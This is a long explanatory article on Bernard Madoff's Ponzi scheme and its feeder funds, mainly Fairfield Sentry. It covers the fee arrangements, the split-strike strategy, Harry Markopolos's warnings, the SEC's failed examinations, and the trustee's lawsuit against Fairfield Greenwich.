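# Madoff's feeder funds and the investors who chose not to ask

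## How Madoff's fraud worked and how feeder funds were paid

Bernard Madoff (1938–2021) was an American stockbroker who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones and reports profits that do not exist. He ran it from Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC (BLMIS), the New York brokerage he had founded in 1960, until federal agents arrested him on 11 December 2008. Much of the money reached him through feeder funds, which collect clients' money, hand most or all of it to another manager, and charge fees. The people who ran these funds, and many of the bankers who dealt with them, were professionals whose job included checking where the money went, and some had evidence that something was wrong. Courts and regulators have spent the years since the arrest working out what those people knew and why so few of them tried to find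 out more.

### What customers saw, and where their money went

BLMIS had two businesses. One was a real and successful market maker, which stood ready to buy and sell shares and earned the difference between the two prices. In 2008 it was the sixth-largest market maker on Wall Street, and Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. The other business, which managed money for clients, was the fraud. It occupied the 17th floor of the same Manhattan building and had a staff of fewer than 24.

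Clients of the 17th floor believed that Madoff bought shares in large US companies for them and protected those shares with options. Their statements listed the trades and showed a balance growing by around 10% a year. That is modest for a Ponzi scheme, which typically pays 20% or more and collapses quickly. Madoff attracted clients with steady returns. One fund that invested with him reported an average of 10.5% a year over 17 years. At the end of November 2008, it reported a gain of 5.6% so far that year, while the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, had lost 38%. New clients usually came in by personal referral, and some existing ones were wary of withdrawing in case Madoff did not let them back.

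The trades on the statements were invented. Madoff said in his guilty plea that he had not traded for these clients since the early 1990s. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* reports early findings that BLMIS executed none of the claimed trades for perhaps 13 of the scheme's 20 or so years. David Sheehan, who leads the recovery lawsuits, thinks the client business was fraudulent from the start. Clients' deposits stayed in a bank account until other clients asked for cash, so the scheme could continue without profits as long as deposits kept pace with withdrawals. It helped that many of the clients were charities. US private foundations must pay out 5% of their funds each year, so foundations with $1 billion invested would need to withdraw only about $50 million a year.

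The fraud collapsed during the financial crisis of 2008, when investors everywhere wanted cash and Madoff's clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion, far more than he had. He confessed to his sons, who went to the authorities. Within days a federal court appointed a lawyer, Irving Picard, as trustee to liquidate BLMIS and recover money for its customers. Madoff pleaded guilty to 11 federal crimes in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years. He died in prison in 2021.

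### Why the fraud has two sizes

Prosecutors calculated that the accounts of Madoff's roughly 4,800 clients had a combined balance of $64.8 billion at the end of November 2008. Picard (2026), in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, puts the loss at approximately $20 billion. Both figures are correct because account balances and losses are different measures.

If a client deposited $1 million in late 1990 and left it alone, her statement 18 years later would show about $5.6 million at 10% a year. She has lost $1 million in cash, and the remaining $4.6 million existed only on BLMIS's paper. A client who deposited the same amount but withdrew $1.5 million along the way is $500,000 ahead, though his last statement may still show a large balance. That $500,000 belonged to other customers. Picard asks clients in this position to return the excess, if necessary through a clawback, a lawsuit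 to recover money that an insolvent firm paid out before it collapsed.

Many customers argued that BLMIS owed them the amounts on their last statements. Judge Burton Lifland of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this in March 2010 in *Memorandum Decision Granting Trustee's Motion for an Order*. He accepted Picard's rule, which the court calls the Net Investment Method and which calculates each claim as deposits less withdrawals. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2012. Using the last statements would have paid some customers fictitious profits at the expense of those who had lost their deposits.

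The figure for lost cash has changed. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Madoff Victims' Recovery Rises to Nearly $10.5bn* gave Picard's older estimate of $17.5 billion in lost principal. Picard (2026) told the bankruptcy court in *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* that by 31 March 2026 he had allowed claims of $20.3 billion, including about $759 million in the previous six months, and had recovered about $15.4 billion, a remarkable amount for a Ponzi scheme. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which compensates customers of failed brokerages, reports that 1,547 of the 2,291 accounts with allowed claims have had them paid in full (SIPC, 2026).

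The Madoff Victim Fund, a separate government fund, had paid more than $4 billion to nearly 41,000 people in 127 countries by the end of 2024, according to My Central Oregon's *Fund for Bernie Madoff victims begins final payout of $131 million* (2024). Madoff had about 4,800 clients, so most of those people must have invested with him through somebody else.

### The split-strike conversion

Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion, which uses call and put options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, and a put option gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price. Options on a stock index settle in cash, with the seller paying the holder the difference between the strike price and the index level.

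Suppose the index stands at 1,000 and a client has $100,000.

1. The manager buys $100,000 of large US shares, chosen so that together they move with the index.
2. He buys put options on the index with a strike price of 970, enough to cover the whole $100,000. If the index falls below 970, the puts pay for the further loss.
3. He sells call options with a strike price of 1,030, again covering $100,000. If the index rises above 1,030, he must pay the further gain to whoever bought the calls. What he receives for the calls covers most of the cost of the puts.

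When the options expire, the client's position looks like this:

| Index ends at | Shares worth | Puts pay | Calls cost | Client has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $90,000 | $7,000 | $0 | $97,000 |
| 990 | $99,000 | $0 | $0 | $99,000 |
| 1,020 | $102,000 | $0 | $0 | $102,000 |
| 1,100 | $110,000 | $0 | $7,000 | $103,000 |

The client can lose no more than 3% and gain no more than 3%, whatever the market does. (The table assumes that the shares track the index exactly and that the puts cost what the calls bring in. If the puts cost $300 more, every figure in the last column drops by $300.)

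This is an ordinary strategy that traders call a collar. Fairfield Sentry's *Private Placement Memorandum* (2006), the offering document of the largest feeder fund, contains the same three steps, with a basket of 35 to 50 stocks from the S&P 100 index, and the same floor and ceiling. Muehlemann and Siddiqui (2000), two analysts at the Swiss bank Julius Baer, had already described the strategy in much the same way when they reviewed and approved the fund.

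A collar smooths returns, but the client still loses money when the market falls. In the table, the client loses 1% when the index slips 1%, and 3% when it crashes. A manager who used the strategy honestly would have had many losing months, unless he was also extraordinarily good at choosing when to be in the market. Harry Markopolos, a Boston options specialist, made the mismatch between the strategy and Madoff's reported returns part of his case to the regulator that the returns were impossible.

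### What a feeder fund does

Fairfield Sentry Limited, the fund behind the 2006 memorandum, is a clear example of this arrangement. Fairfield Greenwich Group, a New York investment firm, set it up in the British Virgin Islands in 1990 and sold its shares, for a minimum of $100,000, to investors outside the United States and to some tax-exempt American ones. The fund then placed the money with BLMIS. Its liquidator, Kenneth Krys, wrote in *Madoff, From A Feeder Fund Perspective, 10 Years Later* that about 95% of its assets, some $7.2 billion, were with Madoff on 31 October 2008. That figure was a statement balance, so it included years of invented profit. Two smaller funds, Fairfield Sigma and Fairfield Lambda, invested through Fairfield Sentry, which put their investors one step further from BLMIS.

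A feeder fund offered investors abroad access to Madoff, who was supposedly hard to reach, and someone to watch him. Under the 2006 memorandum, the duties of the fund's investment manager included choosing and monitoring its investments. Investors were paying for this due diligence, the checks a manager makes before entering an investment and while holding it.

Hedge fund managers normally charge a yearly percentage of the assets and a share of the profits. Madoff charged neither. He told the feeders that he was content with brokerage commissions on the trades, and he left the management and performance fees to them. An honest manager with his record would have been giving up hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One can only infer his motive, but the arrangement suited a fraud. He already had the deposits, so a fee on imaginary profits would only have moved money he had already stolen.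 He needed a reliable supply of new cash, and the fees gave the feeders a strong reason to bring it in and leave it with him. His willingness to forgo the fees was also a red flag, a fact that would lead a competent professional to suspect fraud or serious risk.

Fairfield Greenwich could also share its fees with the agents who introduced investors, and Fairfield Sentry disclosed that such an agent "will have an incentive to recommend that such shareholder remain an investor". The fund disclosed too that nobody had negotiated the fees at arm's length, because affiliates of the fees' recipient had organized the fund.

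### What the fees came to

The 2006 memorandum sets a monthly management fee of one-twelfth of 1% of the fund's value, or about 1% a year, and a quarterly performance fee of 20% of new profits. The performance fee is due only when a share's value passes its previous peak.

Apply those rates to a fund of $7 billion that earns 10%, or $700 million, in a year. The management fee is $70 million. Profit after that fee is $630 million, and 20% of it is $126 million. Fairfield Greenwich would collect about $196 million, and the investors would keep $504 million, a return of 7.2%. (Charging the 20% on the full $700 million instead would bring the total to $210 million.)

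Even this figure is probably low for a year in which investors saw 10%, because a marketing sheet from Fairfield Greenwich Group gives the fund's performance after both fees. For investors to be left with 10%, BLMIS would have had to report a return of about 13.5%, or $945 million, and the fees on that come to roughly $245 million. According to the same sheet, the firm was owned by its employees, 16 of whom held shares.

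Fairfield Sentry's fees had once been lower. In its *Confidential Private Placement Memorandum* (2003), the performance fee was already 20%, but the only yearly percentage was 0.10%, to reimburse an affiliate for administrative work. The 1% fee took effect on 1 October 2004. On $7 billion, the change raises the fixed charge from $7 million to $70 million a year, due whether or not the fund made money. The fund's reported returns were high enough to cover the increase. Its shares rose from $200 in November 1990 to $909.96 in May 2003, or nearly 13% a year.

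These fees were based on fictitious profits but paid in real cash. Because there were no trading gains, that cash could come only from money that investors had put in.

### Who was supposed to check

Three outside firms normally protect a fund's investors from a dishonest manager. The custodian holds the securities and can confirm that they exist. The administrator keeps the books and calculates the value of each fund share independently of the manager. The auditor checks the yearly accounts against evidence, which should include confirmation from the custodian. The custodian should be the first to catch an invented trade, because it would hold no matching securities.

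Fairfield Sentry had a well-known custodian, administrator and auditor. Companies in the Citco group filled the first two roles, and PricewaterhouseCoopers was the auditor. But Madoff's firm, BLMIS, carried out the strategy, and because Citco's custody arrangement allowed for sub-custodians, BLMIS also held substantially all of the fund's assets. This made it the fund's adviser, broker and custodian. It decided on the trades, reported that it had made them, and confirmed that it held the resulting shares.

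The outside firms therefore worked from documents that BLMIS itself produced. The administrator was liable for errors in its arithmetic but not for inaccurate data supplied by brokers. Citco Bank, however, had a duty to supervise its sub-custodians and make periodic enquiries about them. The fund also had a rule against exposing more than 10% of its assets to the solvency of any single counterparty. Nearly everything it owned was at one brokerage, so it complied with the rule only if the shares were really there, in segregated accounts that would survive the brokerage's failure.

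Fairfield Sentry warned investors, in risk factor 17 of 23, that it would not have custody of assets in the split-strike strategy and that the people who did "could misappropriate the securities or funds (or both) of the Fund". Lawyers routinely include such warnings in offering documents to protect the seller, so this one is poor evidence that anyone at Fairfield Greenwich suspected Madoff, but it does show that the firm understood that custody was the weak point.

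### Not suspecting, suspecting and avoiding, knowing

A feeder fund manager might have BLMIS statements listing large option trades and never ask who was on the other side of them, though he could then call that firm to check.

A feeder fund manager may not suspect anything. Madoff is famous, withdrawals arrive on time, and the auditor has signed off, so the manager either never thinks of calling to check or thinks it would waste an afternoon. He may be careless, even badly so, but he believes the statements.

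A feeder fund manager may think there is a good chance that the trades are not real and see that one call could settle it, but not make the call because he doesn't want the answer. The answer might oblige him to take his clients' money out and give up the fees.

Or he may know that there are no trades, because someone at BLMIS told him or he has seen proof, and then the call is pointless for him.

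From outside, these three managers behave alike, and all of them keep collecting fees. Telling them apart takes evidence of what each one thought at the time, such as emails, memos, notes of meetings and what he did with his own money. Exactly what he suspected also matters. Some professionals guessed that Madoff was front-running, which means using his market-making business to trade ahead of his customers' orders. That would have been illegal, but the profits would have been real, so a manager who believed it could think Madoff was a crook and still think his own clients' money was safe.

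## Harry Markopolos's warnings and the regulator that did not act

In late 1999, Harry Markopolos was managing options portfolios at Rampart Investment Management, a Boston firm, when a marketing colleague named Frank Casey told him about a New York manager who almost never lost money. Casey and one of Rampart's partners asked Markopolos to copy the strategy so that Rampart could compete for Madoff's clients. He concluded that nobody could, because the returns were impossible, and in May 2000 he began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Markopolos never invested with Madoff, and he had no access to BLMIS and no inside source. The feeder funds had far more information, so his work gives a rough idea of what they could have found out by trying.

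### What one page of returns gave away

Casey obtained a one-page marketing document from the Broyhill All-Weather Fund, which invested with Madoff. It described the split-strike conversion and listed the monthly returns of an unnamed "Manager B" from January 1993 to March 2000. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, told a House committee that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading it. Rampart had sold a similar, real product that earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk and lost money when the market fell. Markopolos spent a couple of hours comparing Madoff's monthly returns with the S&P 500 in a spreadsheet, and less than half an hour on the options market. In under four hours he believed he had proved the fraud mathematically.

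He put the argument into an eight-page submission, which survives in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) because he emailed it to the agency's Boston office again the following year. Madoff reported a loss in 3 of the 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. (Markopolos told the House committee 28, but his month-by-month table has 26.) All three of Madoff's losses came in months when the index fell, so he reported a profit in the other 23. In August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the index dropped 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%. Markopolos compared Madoff's record to that of a baseball player who bats .966 without anyone suspecting him of cheating.

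A collar does not explain these months. The collar in the earlier example limits a loss to 3% but cannot turn it into a gain. The index fell by 3% or more in 11 of the 87 months. A client with that collar would have lost about 3% in each of those 11 months, but Madoff reported a profit in nine of them.

Madoff's investors said he avoided losses by leaving the market before it fell. One told Markopolos that Madoff had moved entirely into cash in July 1998 and December 1999. Nobody is known to predict markets that reliably, and cash would not have produced the profits he reported. In January 2000 the S&P 500 fell 5.09% and Madoff reported a gain of 2.72%. Treasury bills, the usual place to hold cash, were paying about 5.8% a year, or roughly 0.5% for the month.

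The Broyhill page also listed a correlation of 0.06 between Madoff's returns and the S&P 500. Correlation is 1 when two series move in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.06 gives 0.0036, so the index accounted for less than half of 1% of the variation in Madoff's returns. Yet he claimed to own a basket of the largest US companies, and the options would have reduced the correlation without eliminating it. Markopolos expected a correlation of about 0.5 and would not have questioned anything between 0.3 and 0.6.

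An error in the figures Markopolos gave the SEC worked in Madoff's favor by making his returns look less smooth than they were. Markopolos put their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, at 4.32% a year, a third of the index's 12.88%. But the same table has a monthly figure of 0.83%, which scales to about 2.9% a year when multiplied by the square root of 12. That is 22% of the index's figure, the share he gave Congress in 2009.

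### Whether there were enough options

According to the Broyhill page, the calls Madoff sold and the puts he bought each matched the value of his shares. Markopolos could test that claim because the Chicago Board Options Exchange publishes its open interest, the number of option contracts outstanding at the end of each day.

An option contract on the S&P 100, the index Madoff said he used, covers 100 times the index level. The index closed at 776.75 on 2 May 2000, so one contract covered $77,675 of shares. Open interest that day was 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts.

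- All the calls together covered 102,745 × $77,675 = $7.98 billion of shares.
- All the puts together covered 122,731 × $77,675 = $9.53 billion.

These totals include every investor's contracts, at every strike price and expiry date. Markopolos estimated that Madoff had between $3 billion and $7 billion in the strategy, possibly more. Dividing those amounts by $77,675 gives the number of calls, and the same number of puts, he would have needed.

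| Money in the strategy | Type of hedge | Calls needed (and as many puts) | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Matches the value of the shares | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | Matches the value of the shares | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $3 billion | Cancels the market's movements | 64,400 | 63% | 52% |
| $7 billion | Cancels the market's movements | 150,200 | 146% | 122% |

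The top two rows show the strategy as Madoff described it. These positions are very implausible, since other traders would have noticed someone who held a third of the market, let alone most of it, but they do not exceed the number of options in existence. Markopolos concluded that there were not enough options by taking into account how weakly Madoff's returns were correlated with the market. For a portfolio's returns not to move with the market, its options must offset nearly all of the shares' movements. That takes more contracts, because an option whose strike price is some way from the index moves by less than the index does.

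The bottom two rows assume that when the shares lose $1, the put gains 30 cents and the client's position in the call improves by 30 cents. (The 30 cents is illustrative; Markopolos specified only that it would be under 50.) Each pair of options then recovers 60 cents, so the manager needs 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as many. No exchange could have supplied enough to hedge $7 billion this way. By March 2001 Markopolos had heard that Madoff was managing more than $12 billion, and at that size even the plain hedge would have needed about 154,500 calls, about 50% more than existed in May 2000.

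Madoff could still claim that he bought his options privately from banks, which do not report their contracts to the exchange. Varma, a finance professor who reviewed the argument in December 2008, thought the point about open interest was valid. He also noted Markopolos's reply that private trades would have exceeded the limits banks place on their exposure to any one firm. Markopolos had asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the banks' trading and operations staff, a check that the feeder fund manager in the earlier example could have made by phone.

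### What he had proved

Markopolos had good evidence that Madoff's returns did not come from his stated strategy. He checked the other possible sources, and the dividends on the shares, at 0.94% a year, were far too small to explain the returns. Varma agreed that a split-strike conversion should earn about what Treasury bills pay, and said this is standard teaching in derivatives courses. The strategy removes most of the risk of owning shares, and therefore most of the reward. In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009), Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle later compared the reported returns with what the strategy could have earned on historical prices, and found them well outside its theoretical limits.

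None of this showed that Madoff made no trades. He might have been front-running and using the split-strike story as cover. Markopolos calculated that advance knowledge of customers' orders was worth 3 to 12 cents a share over periods of 1 to 15 minutes, and in 2000 he considered front-running a likely explanation. His submission that year was therefore more cautious than his later testimony. He wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions" and that the excellent returns might even be real.

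Markopolos ruled out front-running, or nearly ruled it out, on a marketing trip to Europe in 2002. He met 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds, and all of them boasted that Madoff had closed his fund to new investors but would make an exception for them. A Ponzi scheme needs new deposits to survive, but a front-runner has a limited number of customer orders to exploit, so extra money lowers his returns and makes him easier to catch. Markopolos took these flattering offers as the best evidence that the money was gone.

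### The submissions of 2000 and 2001

Ed Manion, a former trader and fund manager on the SEC's Boston staff, arranged for Markopolos to present his case in May 2000 to Grant Ward, who ran enforcement there. Markopolos offered to prove in 25 minutes that one of three things was true: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from some other process, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. He and Manion left convinced that Ward had not understood the case. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) attributes the decision not to pursue the case to Ward and treats his testimony about it as suspect.

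The submission was also an odd document. Markopolos feared for his safety, asked for complete anonymity, and offered to go undercover with an SEC audit team under a new identity and in disguise. He included hearsay, labeled as such, alongside his calculations. In one damning account, a London firm that invested Arab clients' money asked to send in accountants from one of the big firms, was told that only Madoff's brother could audit the performance, and invested more than $200 million anyway.

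Markopolos told Congress that he resubmitted the case in October 2001, after Manion called him to say it must have fallen through the cracks. His email to Manion with the original submission attached is dated 1 March 2001, and the Inspector General's findings give the same date. Boston passed the 2001 version to the New York office, which covered Madoff's firm. New York did not contact Markopolos or open an investigation.

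He mentioned in that email that journalists at the hedge fund trade publication MARHedge were working from the same material. Michael Ocrant's article, "Madoff tops charts; skeptics ask how", appeared there on 1 May 2001, after Ocrant had visited BLMIS and met Madoff. Within a week, Erin Arvedlund published another skeptical article in Barron's, a widely read financial weekly. Kotz (2009) quoted both articles to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. The first described Madoff's "astonishing ability to time the market" and reported that experts wondered why nobody could match him. In the second, a former investor said it was naïve to take the split-strike conversion at face value.

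Existing investors did not leave, and the SEC did not open a case. According to Hedgeye's *Read It And Weep*, an investment firm's commentary on the Inspector General's report, there was no record that others in the SEC's examinations office reviewed the Barron's article until years later. Both articles gave investors reason to ask Madoff for an explanation, and professionals could no longer claim that doubts about him were private gossip. But investors who did not ask could keep receiving statements that showed a gain almost every month.

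### Two examinations that did not compare notes

The SEC sent examiners to look at Madoff before Markopolos returned to the agency, because of complaints from other people. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager wrote to question whether Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed, and the Washington office took up the letter. In April 2004 SEC staff found emails in which employees of another investment firm had worked out that he could not be trading that many, and the New York office took those up.

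Kotz, then the SEC's Inspector General, found that neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it to the New York team. Both teams concentrated on front-running and made no serious attempt to find out whether Madoff was trading at all. Both also discovered that his secretive client business was making much more money than his well-known market-making operation, but no examiner thought this needed explaining. Posner reports in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled* that one team chose front-running because that was its area of expertise.

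The New York examination turned up evidence that should have ended the fraud. An assistant director wrote to the financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades and asked for the activity of certain feeder funds over a set period. The institution replied that there had been no transactions. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners on the case testified that they never saw the reply.

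### The 2005 submission and the 2006 inquiry

In October 2005 Manion arranged another meeting, this time with Mike Garrity, a branch chief in the Boston office. Garrity spent several hours with Markopolos and had him explain the difficult parts on a whiteboard until Garrity understood them. He then looked into the case, found irregularities, and put Markopolos in touch with the New York office. This is evidence that an SEC official without a background in derivatives could follow the argument if he was willing to take the time.

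The new submission was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Institutional Investor's *The Number 29* counts 29 reasons for doubt in it, and Markopolos now called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He sent the revised version on 7 November to Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief in New York. She and Simona Suh, a staff attorney, asked Peter Lamore for his view because he had just helped examine BLMIS.

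In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting*, an email chain of 10 November, Lamore (2005) told two colleagues that the office had heard these allegations before, that Markopolos was "on a fishing expedition", and that he wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud. One of them, John Nee, replied that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does" but that a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely from what they had seen. Lamore agreed, admitting that the earlier talk of a Ponzi scheme had spooked him but that he felt better after reading the analysis. A few days later, another examiner, William Ostrow, explained that Markopolos did not know the trades took place in Europe.

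Lamore appears to have been sincere, but his reasons were poor. The New York examiners had seen records that Madoff supplied but had never checked them with anyone outside BLMIS. An outside reply reporting no activity had never reached them. The enforcement lawyers then treated the examiners' confidence as independent confirmation.

Markopolos's interest in money was no better a reason to discount his evidence. Skinner (2008) reproduces the passage in which he told the SEC that it paid no reward for reporting a Ponzi scheme and that he was reporting this one because it was right. In the covering email below Lamore's comments, he also explained that rewards applied only to insider-trading cases, and that he had added wording in case this one involved front-running, so he did hope for a reward if that less likely theory was correct. The later *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, by her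 lawyers Morvillo Abramowitz, cites a more awkward email, dated 18 October 2005, in which Markopolos told his associates how they might profit personally if a Madoff scandal became public. It is reasonable for an investigator to be wary of a tipster with a financial interest, but Markopolos's motives had no bearing on how many options existed in Chicago or whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

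Suh, Cheung and Lamore opened an inquiry immediately. They requested documents from BLMIS and from Fairfield Greenwich, which told them that it audited Madoff and had no concerns. They questioned Madoff under oath on 19 May 2006. According to The Royal Gazette, he attributed his returns to his "feel" for when to enter and leave the market. The staff did not know enough about options to see that this did not explain the returns.

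The inquiry focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether feeder funds had adequately disclosed his role. He eventually agreed to register. Suh drafted the recommendation to close the case in November 2007, writing that the staff had found no evidence of fraud. Cheung's lawyers call the registration a real gain because it exposed the client business to inspection, and they say Cheung expected an examination within a year. The SEC did not conduct one before Madoff confessed.

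Markopolos kept sending material in the meantime. In June 2007 he forwarded the offering documents of a fund that used borrowed money to promise investors a little over three times Madoff's returns, which he took as a sign that the scheme was short of new cash. In April 2008 a mutual friend put him in touch with Jonathan Sokobin, the SEC's new director of risk assessment. After they spoke, Markopolos sent him an email titled *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*. In it he added that a fund manager had asked Madoff for his trade tickets, compared them with the public feed that reports US option trades, found that none of them matched, and withdrawn his money. Markopolos tried to call Sokobin a few times, never heard back, and gave up.

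### The records that staff did not get

Eight months later Madoff confessed, and the SEC's chairman asked Kotz to investigate the agency. Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. It identified six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, counting the several versions of Markopolos's complaint as one, and concluded that the SEC never competently investigated any of them.

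The SEC inspector general's outside experts considered it essential in any suspected Ponzi scheme to confirm the trades with an independent party. SEC staff had at least six opportunities to do so. Most involved either the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central record of the shares that US brokerages hold, or the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator at the time.

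| When | Record outside Madoff's control | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC's record of his shares | Obtained the DTC records from Madoff |
| Washington examination, 2004–05 | NASD's trade data | Drafted a request and did not send it |
| New York examination, 2004–05 | Activity at the institution that supposedly cleared his trades | Learned that there was none and did not pursue it |
| Inquiry, 2006 | NASD's record of his options on a given date | Learned that he had none and did not pursue it |
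| Inquiry, 2006 | European banks that supposedly traded options with him | Drafted a request and did not send it |
| Inquiry, 2006 | His account at DTC | Took the account number from Madoff and did not check it |

In 1992 the SEC investigated an associate of Madoff's who had raised money for him and promised clients complete safety. The staff suspected the associate of running a Ponzi scheme, made sure he repaid his customers, and were reassured when he did. They seem not to have considered that Madoff might have used other clients' money for the repayments. Kotz believed that a direct request to DTC would very probably have exposed the fraud then, 16 years before it collapsed.

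The European banks mattered most in 2006. Madoff claimed that his options were private contracts with them, so the staff could read an empty record at the NASD as harmless. A bank's denial that it had ever traded with him would have left him with no explanation. ABA Journal reports that after giving the SEC his DTC account number, Madoff thought it was "the end, game over" and expected to be caught on the Monday.

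### Why the staff did not ask

There is plenty of evidence of incompetence at the SEC. The examiners and lawyers were inexperienced and poorly supervised. *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by outside experts for the SEC Office of Inspector General, found critical mistakes in nearly every aspect of the examinations. According to an SEC transcript, Suh testified that her supervisor gave her the case because she had time. The staff believed Madoff's account of his returns because they did not understand options.

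It does not explain the unsent letters. Somebody in Washington knew that the NASD's data would be informative and wrote a request for it, and somebody in New York did the same for the European banks. They had thought of the right question, and it needed no mathematics. The Washington examiners said that the data would have taken too long to review. Cheung's lawyers say that getting foreign records through the SEC's international office would have been slow, that the staff tried American affiliates of two of the banks, and that they cannot be certain why the effort stopped.

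Records also show that SEC staff deferred to Madoff, mostly during examinations. HuffPost's *Madoff Claimed He Was "On The Short List"* quotes the Inspector General's account of a conference call in which a senior Washington examiner reminded junior New York staff that Madoff was "a very well-connected, powerful, person". One of them took this as a warning not to push him without substantial evidence. According to a press report reposted under the heading *I'm not sure whether to laugh or cry when I read this*, Madoff charmed the New York examiners with stories, but when they pushed him he became so angry that veins stood out on his neck, and their superior discouraged them from forcing the issue. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby complained that staff had shown more deference to Madoff, who kept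 misleading them, than to the people who spotted his fraud.

Yet deference did not stop the SEC from opening cases about Madoff, and the enforcement staff made him register despite his strong resistance. Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had tried to influence the work, or that an SEC official's romance with Madoff's niece had affected it. But Madoff's reputation seems to have led staff to demand less proof from him. They caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain them, and accepted explanations they would probably have checked if a stranger had given them.

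The case for career incentives is weaker, at least for the usual claim that SEC lawyers go easy on powerful people they hope to work for. Kotz found no financial or other improper connection that influenced anyone on the Madoff cases. Cheung's lawyers call the idea a myth and list large companies she had pursued, including Adelphia and Citigroup. They wrote to protect her reputation before the Inspector General reported, so their account isn't conclusive, but nobody has produced evidence against her on this point. Markopolos told Congress that he did not know whether the cause was political interference or incompetence.

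In their own defense, the lawyers described more mundane incentives. Cheung's branch had few attorneys and a heavy caseload, and SEC management was pressing it to work through a backlog of unpaid debts. The commissioners had let staff know that they would not grant subpoena power unless somebody had already withheld documents. Under those conditions, getting Madoff to register gave the staff a result they could record, while a request to a foreign bank meant months of work on a theory they thought their colleagues had disproved. This is an excuse, but it is also a fairly convincing explanation of why people who were not corrupt and had no fees at stake did not ask the decisive question.

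The SEC's failure then helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured people who had doubts. Fairfield Greenwich's confidence in Madoff had, in turn, reassured the SEC's enforcement staff.

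## Fairfield Greenwich, the largest feeder fund

Fairfield Greenwich had been placing money with Madoff for 16 years when it told the SEC that it had no concerns about him. Irving Picard, the trustee, sued the firm and its partners in 2009 and says they knew that BLMIS was not trading. They say that Madoff deceived them, and no court has decided who is right. *Trustee's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Picard, 2026) sets out the case against them. Picard also had to reprint and answer the 173 facts they rely on in *Trustee's Responses to Defendants' Statement of Material Facts* (Picard, 2026), so the outline of their defense is public too. Nearly all the evidence about how the firm worked internally comes from this lawsuit. Picard's lawyers chose most of it and no jury has heard the partners' answers, so much of it is still allegation.

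### From a test deposit to $7 billion

Walter Noel, a private banker, set up a consulting firm in 1983 to advise foreign clients on American investments. In 1987 he rented part of his office in Greenwich, Connecticut, to Fred Kolber & Co., a fund manager whose minority partner, Jeffrey Tucker, had been a lawyer in the SEC's enforcement division. The steady returns of Kolber's hedged options fund impressed Noel. By early 1989 the fund and its offshore counterpart held about $125 million, and Noel and Tucker concluded that the strategy could not absorb much more money.

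They looked for another investment, and Tucker's father-in-law, who had an account at BLMIS, introduced them to Madoff. They said they discussed his strategy and past returns with him and read his regulatory filing, which disclosed no disciplinary action. In July 1989 they made a test investment of $1.5 million. The returns satisfied them, and Fairfield Sentry opened its account at BLMIS the following year.

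The men who sent Madoff billions for an options strategy had therefore already seen another options strategy reach its capacity at $125 million. The comparison is loose, since Madoff claimed to use options on a major index, where the market is far deeper. But they had reason to see size as a problem even without hearing it from Markopolos.

In 1992 the SEC shut down Avellino & Bienes, one of Madoff's largest sources of new money, for operating as an unregistered investment company. Picard argues that Fairfield Greenwich took its place and also gave Madoff access to foreign investors he had not yet reached and a sales force that would answer their questions for him.

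Before Madoff's arrest, Fairfield Sentry deposited $4.25 billion with BLMIS and withdrew $3.20 billion, so it lost about $1.05 billion in cash. Its October 2008 statements showed a balance of about $7.2 billion, of which about $6 billion never existed. Fairfield Greenwich received over $800 million in fees from this one fund between 2002 and 2008 (Hirsch 2026, *Initial Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch*), equal to more than three-quarters of the fund's cash loss.

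### What the checkers could check

In January 1995 Tucker hired Gil Berman, a retired options trader he knew from Kolber's firm, to report each month on the BLMIS statements. Berman testified that Tucker told him to "please just report the activity" and to leave out "editorial commentary". He worked only from the monthly statements. Fairfield Greenwich also forwarded the daily trading records, but they usually arrived weeks or months after he had delivered his report, and there were too many to go through. Fairfield Greenwich did not give him the guidelines that Madoff had agreed to follow, so he could not test the trades against them.

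The firm described his work to others in much grander terms. According to notes of a meeting in April 2000, Tucker told the fund's auditors that Berman "ensures consistency of the trading prices". In 2003 the firm told Banco Atlantico, an investor, that it had hired Berman to "independently review and verify all portfolio activity". Berman testified that he had never done any work on trading prices. But Picard accepts in his responses that Berman's reports identified whether trades fell within the day's price range. If they did, Berman did more than he remembered, and the partners had his notes on any trade he found outside the range.

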